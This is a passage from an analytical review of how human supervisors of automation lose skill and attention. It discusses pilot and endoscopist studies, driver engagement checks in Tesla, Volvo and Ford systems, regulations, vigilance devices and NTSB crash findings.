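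Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues also tried hiding the backup, on the theory that people cannot rely on something they do not know exists. Half of the drivers with the backup saw a display showing when it was active, and the rest believed they were driving an ordinary car. Distraction was almost the same in both groups, at 53% and 55%. Few drivers would have had time to become dependent on a visible backup in under three minutes. The owner of a real car would also presumably discover a hidden one.

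## Studies of pilots' and doctors' skills under automation

Studies of airline pilots and doctors give better evidence about long-term skill than short experiments on shared control, because pilots and doctors use automation at work for months or decades. Some of their skills involve manual control, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course. Others are cognitive, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, diagnosing a failure or noticing something no machine has flagged.

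Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than manual skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency in instrument flying and then did not fly for four months. Well-learned hand control held up surprisingly well, but cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, visualising the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly.

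### Airline pilots without their usual automation

Pilots who supervise an autopilot are still flying, so they may keep skills that a complete break would weaken. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls), and by hand using only the basic instruments.

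The pilots mostly flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area by hand, they left their assigned course only once in 96 opportunities. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases by hand and 2% with the autopilot, and more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 19% of cases by hand and 8% with the autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant, but a sample of 16 pilots is too small to rule out a real difference. Pilots controlled speed less well when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

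The researchers then took away the flight computer, so pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. Separately, they introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings for them.

| Task | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Find the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
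| Hold altitude with a lagging altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were wrong | 15 |

Almost all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but keeping up with the flight was harder. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. During the instrument faults, nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

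These results show how well the pilots performed, but not how much skill they had lost, because the study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Many pilots who fly by hand every day might also fail to handle a false airspeed reading. The copilot was working for the researchers and gave none of the help that a real colleague would. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is therefore suggestive, and it depends partly on how strictly researchers judge hand control. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

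Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing maintain their cognitive skills by practising them, while those whose minds wander lose them. But mind wandering may cause more mistakes at the time without any loss of skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

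### Recent hand-flying and performance

If skill depends on practice, pilots who have recently flown by hand should do better. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline. They flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing because of low cloud. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all had just passed their annual licence check.

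The pilots had flown an average of three extended approaches by hand in the previous month, ranging from none to ten. Those who had flown more of these approaches kept a steadier airspeed on the simulated approach. The correlation between recent practice and variation in airspeed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Poor airspeed control contributes to many accidents that involve weak hand-flying. Long experience of older, less automated aircraft was not significantly related to how accurately pilots held their speed or path, though it was related to how they moved the controls.

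Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience, but the reported statistics exaggerate the contrast. A correlation of 0.38 has a p-value of 0.010 for long experience but 0.005 for recent practice, which implies that Ebbatson used two-tailed tests for the first and more lenient one-tailed tests for the second. With two-tailed tests throughout, recent practice would be significantly related to five measures of performance and long experience to six. There were also more than 70 measures, so three or four would probably reach significance by chance. The most persuasive result for recent practice is the one for airspeed, because it is the strongest and concerns what the aircraft actually did.

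Self-selection is a more basic problem. Pilots often decide when to switch the autopilot off, and some may fly by hand more often because they are good at it. That would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect. The bias could also run the other way, if pilots who feel rusty practise more. Ebbatson acknowledges that attitudes to risk may influence how much pilots fly by hand.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared airline pilots whose work gives them different amounts of practice. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots, divided equally between captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately. Fleet type predicted performance better than any other factor, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying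 experience.

Selecting pilots at random makes the sample more representative, but it does not randomize which fleet they fly in. Long-haul pilots may differ in other ways, such as age or the aircraft they fly. They also both use automation heavily and make few flights, so the comparison cannot show how much of the deficit automation caused. Still, pilots' daily choices about the autopilot cannot easily explain a difference between whole fleets, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of practice than a correlation among pilots in the same fleet.

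### What pilots forget about the automation itself

Skills other than hand-flying may also need practice. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American aviation regulator, the FAA, compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown an airliner for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown one for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

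Knowledge of the autopilot and flight computer seemed to fade most. Pilots who had been away longest were more likely to choose the wrong automatic mode, and some could not remember how to select the one they wanted. Often, pilots who had been away knew what information they needed but not where to find it. They also seemed worse at gathering and combining information and at making estimates, while their planning and prediction seemed to decline less. They largely retained their knowledge of how aircraft fly and of familiar airports.

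The differences are tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and time away did not explain every weakness. Half of the 24 pilots entered the instructions for a holding pattern incorrectly, and the current pilots did no better than the rest. Eleven of the absent pilots returned about five months later. Five of them accepted a request to climb faster, and three of those five miscalculated the required rate of climb.

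Lubold and colleagues recommend continual reinforcement, but they compared pilots by time away from flying, not by how much refresher practice they had received. Their findings do show that periodic manual flying has a limit, because it gives no practice in choosing automatic modes or finding information in the flight computer. A pilot who had not flown for a year would need to practice these skills as well as manual flying.

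### Regulators' advice to fly by hand

The FAA has urged airlines for years to encourage manual flying. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports the agency's advice that crews consider possible threats and errors when judging whether conditions are suitable. The FAA's more recent non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that every pilot be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand and that airlines identify appropriate opportunities to do so on ordinary flights.

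Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. Before allowing it, airlines should consider the phase of flight, workload, altitude, weather, traffic and the crew's experience. Pilots should understand that they must use automation when they are very busy, when the airspace is crowded or when a procedure requires an autopilot's precision. These recommendations are not mandatory either, and EASA decided the concern did not justify a binding safety directive.

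The restrictions are sensible, since practising with passengers aboard is itself risky. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They switched it off and continued, but the pilot let the speed fall too far and the tail struck the runway. Investigators considered the pilot's hand-flying inadequate. An airline could reasonably conclude that its pilots need more practice, or that they should practise in a simulator.

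But the restrictions also limit practice to easy conditions, and pilots are most likely to need the skill in hard ones. The practice pilots choose may be easier still. Of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment, 11 flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two did so that often with both off. None practised navigating by radio beacons alone. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director by hand keeps instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows which way to steer.

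Monitoring flight data may also discourage practice. EASA advises airlines to use this data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (Halldale, 2025) reports a survey finding that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger an alert in the data. Airlines could ease this concern by assuring pilots that small deviations during practice will not count against them.

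Evidence that pilots lose skill does not show that these policies restore it. EASA supports its advice with studies of skill loss, but it cites no measurement of skill or accidents before and after an airline adopted that advice. The pilot studies above don't test the policies either, because they compare individuals and fleets. Europe would be a good place to compare policies, because some airlines there require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. The comparison would have to allow for differences in training, routes and recruitment.

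### Doctors who work with and without AI

In doctors, automation may weaken the skill of noticing abnormalities. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

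In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

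| Procedures | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. These adenomas matter more for cancer, but they were too rare for a precise comparison.

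The study did not include centres that never introduced AI. Like the before-and-after studies of hospital alerts, it therefore cannot rule out the effect of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients examined without AI, so adjustment could not fully account for a change in the mix of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

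The result for procedures with AI adds to this doubt. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be low both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

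Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, which bears on those trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares aided and unaided procedures from the same period will overstate AI's benefit. In their data, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided procedures from the same period, but nothing compared with those done before AI was introduced.

Detection also fell unevenly. It dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest drop. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

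Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help. Budzyń and colleagues consider this likely and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI. Such a habit would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and feedback on missed growths might correct it better than extra practice.

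AI might even improve doctors' skills, because it can teach them by pointing out growths they would have missed. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes this view of a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, and calls the study a "reassuring signal".

The Polish study is also relevant to scheduled work without AI. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors did 47% of the later procedures without it. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half of the procedures unaided did not prevent it. That is discouraging for periodic manual operation as a remedy, although constant use of AI might have caused a larger fall. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to use AI every day and others to have regular days without it, then testing all the doctors unaided. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover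 trials to check their result.

### How much practice, and at what?

The evidence is clearest that practice should cover the skill at risk. For experienced pilots, that is less often steering than navigation, diagnosis and knowledge of the automation. Crews can practise navigation on a quiet flight by working out the aircraft's position and next step before looking at the computer's answer. Diagnosis needs a simulator, because nobody should create a fault with passengers aboard, and the faults need to vary. In the 747 experiment, pilots whose regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

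It is less certain how often pilots need to practise. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months without any practice is too long for cognitive skills, yet American rules let pilots go six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments. Ebbatson found performance differences related to practice within the previous month, which seems to conflict with the other studies' finding that hand control lasts. This may be because Ebbatson tested flying on one engine in a crosswind, which demands much more than a routine approach, and measured small variations in speed, while Casner and colleagues counted only large errors. Monthly practice may therefore be worthwhile for demanding manoeuvres and unnecessary for basic control, but a correlation cannot establish the minimum needed.

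There is even less evidence on how long a practice session should be. The pilot studies used the number of approaches flown or months without practice as their measures, not minutes of practice, and EASA leaves both frequency and duration to the airlines. Ten-minute spells of manual control improved monitoring in the laboratory, but they are no guide to session length because the experiments tested attention within a single session, not skill months later.

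These findings may not carry over to the later operators Bainbridge worried about, who never did the work by hand. Lasting hand control depends on thorough initial training, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if airlines reduce it. A trainee who has always had a flight computer or an AI that marks growths may first need practice to acquire the skill, which could take far more time than maintaining it.

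## Engagement checks observed in everyday use

Practice can maintain a supervisor's skills, but it does not show whether they are paying attention at a given moment. No device on sale can detect what a person is thinking, so engagement checks look for outward signs of attention. Inattentive supervisors can pass each kind of check in a different way.

| Check | What it detects | How an inattentive person can pass |
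|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering wheel | Small turning forces | Nudge the wheel with a hand or knee |
| Touch-sensitive steering wheel | Contact with the rim | Rest a hand on it |
| Camera facing the driver | Direction of the eyes or head | Look at the road while thinking of something else |
| Button on a timer | A response within a set time | Press it out of habit |
| Planted test item | Whether the person finds a fake fault or threat | Learn to recognise the fakes |

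### From a flashing light to a lockout

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, has studied how people respond to these checks over several weeks of ordinary driving. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), one of its studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people who each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all had 90 minutes of training. Tesla's Autopilot used steering torque to check engagement. The cars also had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not use it for this at the time.

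When the sensor detected too little steering, Autopilot went through four stages:

1. **Silent reminder.** A small icon of grey hands on a wheel appeared with a message to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed at the top of the central screen. This lasted up to about 15 seconds.
2. **One tone.** The hands turned red and the light flashed faster. This stage lasted three seconds on average.
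3. **Two tones.** The last stage followed almost immediately.
4. **Slowdown and lockout.** A large red icon appeared, a tone sounded continuously and the car slowed down. Automatic steering was then unavailable for the rest of the drive.

Drivers could end the sequence before the lockout by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll buttons. Autopilot sometimes skipped stages, and on three occasions it went straight from the silent reminder to the lockout.

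The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the reminders at the silent stage.

| Week | Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the louder stages but did not become more attentive. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people discovered "windows of opportunity" in which they could do other things before the sequence escalated.

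Total time under a reminder hardly changed. Multiplying the estimated rates by the average durations gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4. Drivers had replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. The evidence on where they looked is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, but glances at the car's screen fell by 8, so time looking at the road may have stayed about the same.

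The sensor also detected hands poorly. In 52% of the silent reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts they could check. These drivers were touching the wheel without turning it enough to register. On 126 occasions, others satisfied the sensor with a knee or another part of the body.

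Responding to the check also took attention away from traffic. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder but only 56% during it, mostly because they were looking at the screen. These reminders lasted about three seconds on average but were frequent.

Mueller and colleagues regard the fall in lockouts as evidence that the penalty deters misuse. That is plausible, but one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and nobody in the study drove a car without the lockout feature. The drivers could have learned to satisfy the sensor just to stop the noise. Three tried to switch the automatic steering back on after a lockout, so they may have missed or misunderstood the message. The researchers also examined behaviour only around reminders, so the study doesn't show how distracted people were during the rest of each trip.

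### Distraction with hands on the wheel

A second IIHS study sampled behaviour throughout motorway trips. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 drivers in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed, and used a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as distracted when they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something else that needed their eyes and hands.

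Dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both.

| Share of time distracted | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
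| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted in the second half of the study. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start.

Group B is the clearest example of how a hand on the wheel can be a poor sign of attention. These drivers kept at least one hand there almost all the time with Pilot Assist on, yet in the last two weeks they were distracted for about a quarter of that time, mainly by eating, grooming and handling objects. That figure comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, and the corresponding figure for group A comes from an hour. Group C has far more data, nearly 26 hours over the four weeks, but its difference from manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

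The second update had added a red icon and escalating tones to the hands-on-wheel warning, so group C, the most distracted group, also had the strongest warnings. The warnings may not have caused the distraction, because group C also drove more, used automation more and had training that emphasised the benefits of automation, while the other groups' training emphasised its limitations. But the stronger warnings did not prevent a high level of distraction, and group C had both hands off the wheel slightly more often in the second half of the study than in the first.

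### Tesla's recall and the inquiry into it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to prevent misuse. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts:

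- Stricter attention checks when a car approached traffic controls, such as traffic lights, away from highways.
- Closer monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly forced Autopilot to shut off. The limit was three or five times, depending on whether the car had a camera available in the cabin.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models.
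- An optional setting to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the speed control, making it more obvious that the car was no longer steering itself.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's recall remedy in April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering while the speed control stayed on. These crashes do not show that the recall failed, because even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed for that comparison.

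When NHTSA engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began, so a driver who covered the camera might still face much the same check as before. The single-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could reverse it, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it.

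By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention with the new checks.

Tesla has since withdrawn Autopilot in the United States, in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). A California judge had ruled the previous month that the name was misleading. Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system still requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA has told Tesla it is concerned that a feature recommending this system when the driver may be unable to supervise continuously could encourage drowsy people to rely on the car. In March 2026, the regulator also widened a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving to more than three million cars, but that investigation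 concerns poor driving conditions (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

The dispute over driver monitoring was still active in September 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a congressman asked the regulator to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving after videos showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that he asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, and that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla wanted to keep confidential. The videos are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common sleeping is or how often the monitoring wakes drivers in time.

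### What the rules require

UN Regulation 79, the older international rule for automatic lane keeping, requires the system to monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel. A driver who holds it while reading a phone therefore satisfies the rule. The system must show a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go and add a sound by 30 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch off within another 30 seconds.

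UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024 and covers more capable driver assistance, also requires cars to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road, escalate their warnings and respond safely if the driver remains unresponsive.

The European Union separately requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026, whether or not the car can steer itself. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. New cars must also warn drowsy drivers, but manufacturers may infer drowsiness from how the person steers, which is of little use while the car is steering itself.

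In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard that would require cars with combined steering and speed assistance to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the official US guidance on how these systems should communicate with drivers was almost a decade out of date. The IIHS has tried to fill the gap by rating manufacturers' safeguards, though a poor rating does not keep a car off the market.

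### Trains, ships and baggage screening

Railways have used engagement checks for far longer. The original dead man's control stopped the train if the driver released a handle or pedal, but an unconscious driver's weight could keep a pedal down. Later vigilance devices therefore required repeated actions. In a common German version, the driver has to release a pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a warning sounds, and the emergency brake engages about five seconds after the light. American locomotive alerters also reset when the driver performs ordinary actions such as moving the throttle, so a driver who is busy gets fewer interruptions. The federal formula sets the alerter's interval in seconds by dividing 2,400 by the track speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph.

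Responding to a regular check can become a reflex. A related British system, the Automatic Warning System, sounds a horn as a train approaches a cautionary or stop signal and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button. Drivers on busy lines may cancel the horn many times in a trip, and British accident inquiries have linked some cases of trains passing danger signals to drivers who cancelled the warning automatically without acting on it. Pressing the button shows that the driver is awake enough to respond to a horn, but the driver may not have understood the signal.

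Watch alarms on ships' bridges have a similar limitation. The international standard requires the officer on watch to reset the alarm at an interval the crew sets between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer does not respond to a light, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds and in the captain's or another officer's quarters 15 seconds later. Holding the button down does not extend the interval. The alarm is a sensible way to get help when a lone officer has fallen asleep or collapsed. But a ship moving at 15 knots travels three nautical miles in 12 minutes, and an officer who is awake but busy with paperwork can keep resetting the alarm.

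Baggage screening comes closer to testing the job itself. Threat image projection inserts a fake weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The system then reveals the test if the screener reports the item, or shows them what they missed if they don't. Screeners therefore get regular practice and feedback on threats they might otherwise never see, which is consistent with the learning model of complacency.

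Laboratory research supports the idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. This is direct evidence of better detection, but only among laboratory volunteers. Real bombs at airports are too rare to show whether planted images help screeners find them. Good scores on the planted images may also partly reflect familiarity with the system's picture library.

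Planted items would be difficult to use on a road, because a fake obstacle could make a driver swerve. They suit work where a false alarm does little harm and the supervisor has time to learn that the event was a test.

### Does a check only teach people to pass it?

The Tesla study is the best evidence for this criticism. Its drivers learned how long they could ignore a reminder and what would end it, and some used a knee to satisfy the sensor. But some of the increase in distraction could reflect growing familiarity with the car, because the Volvo drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted when driving by hand. To separate this effect from that of learning how the checks work, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to different checks and measure where they look throughout each trip.

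Learning to pass a check is harmless, or even useful, when passing requires doing part of the job. Drivers have to look up to pass a good gaze camera's check, but they can pass a torque sensor's check without seeing the road. In the Volvo test-track experiments, gaze-triggered reminders got drivers to look at the road more. A lockout gives drivers another reason to respond before the last warning. In the Tesla study, escalated reminders per mile fell by 64% over the month, although that system measured torque rather than gaze.

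Replacing long lapses with short ones can be worthwhile even if the total time looking away stays the same. Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time, and a hazard becomes unavoidable if the driver does not see it within three seconds. If each glance away lasts ten seconds, the driver will see hazards that appear in the first seven seconds too late. These are 70% of the hazards that arise during glances away, or 14% of all hazards. If each glance away lasts two seconds, the driver will look back in time for all of them. Real drivers also need time to understand what they see, so short glances away are not safe in every case, but limiting long ones could still prevent crashes.

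Drivers can still evade a simple timer. With a five-second limit, a driver could look at a phone for four seconds, look up for one and repeat without triggering a warning, despite looking away 80% of the time. A camera system can prevent this by counting glances over a longer period. Mueller and colleagues similarly suggest timing reminders based on how often a driver has triggered earlier ones and how far those escalated.

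Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (*Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, 2021) recommend combining such monitoring with lockouts and designs that keep drivers involved before their attention lapses. They warn that adopting only some of these measures could make disengagement more dangerous. A gaze camera, for example, would have detected little wrong with the drivers on the Volvo test track who watched an obstacle approach and crashed because they expected the car to avoid it.

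## What accident investigations show about these remedies

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what a supervisor and the automation were doing before a crash. Their reports combine established facts, such as a recorded speed, with judgements about what would have happened if the supervisor had paid attention or the design had been different. These judgements may be sound, but they are harder to check than the facts.

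### Ford's hands-free system

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved roads without requiring hands on the wheel. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. A driver who looks away for five seconds gets an alert, which escalates and ends in braking if they still do not look at the road. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

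The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the camera data from both cars. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (speed limit) | 75 mph (70) | 72 mph (45) |
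| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Central screen for 4 seconds, road for 1 | Road throughout |
| System's rating of the driver in those 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He was looking away from the road 80% of the time, but he received no warning because each glance up reset the timer.

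It is less clear that a better timer would have saved the other driver. When the alert came eight seconds before impact, the Ford was almost 900 feet from the stopped car, with a clear view of it on a straight, lit road. The driver had received another alert 21 seconds earlier. Both times he must have looked up at least briefly, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds straight, or for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The three-second rule would have brought the last alert forward by two to five seconds. The effect of the ten-second rule is uncertain, because the records do not show whether the driver looked at the road for two seconds between his known glances away. NTSB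 says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the records establish only 10 to 13 seconds, because most of the first glance came before that period.

Investigators of the Philadelphia crash found a different weakness in the camera system, which could mistake looking at a phone for looking through the windscreen. A photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E and had someone look at a phone held there, the system made this mistake whether the phone was upright or sideways.

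That test shows that the camera could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. It is an inference that the driver was using her phone, because her phone records show no call or text at the time and the investigators could not examine the phone itself. She had also been drinking. NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Even if the camera had recognised the phone, she might not have responded in time.

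In both cases, the NTSB judged that an attentive driver could at least have begun trying to avoid the crash, although for Philadelphia it assumed a driver traveling at the speed limit. The evidence is stronger for San Antonio, where the road allowed a clear view for about 12 seconds and a driver ahead had changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the road allowed a view for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, or eight at the speed limit. But another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of the Ford, and investigators could not determine how long that car had blocked the Ford driver's view.

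The check mattered so much because the car had little other protection in these conditions. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, since braking for a sign or bridge by mistake could cause a crash. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

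NTSB recommended that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and that Ford improve its own. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to keep glances away as short as possible. NTSB also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and do more to limit speeding. It asked for requirements that cars record data about the automation, because it had depended on Ford to retrieve much of its evidence.

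In a further recommendation, NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design". One example is shared steering. NTSB cites research in which a system that yielded easily to the driver's steering kept the car less precisely in its lane but improved engagement. This benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off, but neither driver in the two crashes was doing so. NTSB considers engagement by design a stronger approach than warnings. The crashes support its criticism of the monitoring, but they did not test engagement by design.

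The recommendations are not binding. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford promised to consider them seriously. NHTSA, which has enforcement power, was still investigating the crashes when ArcaMax covered the findings.

### Uber's test vehicle

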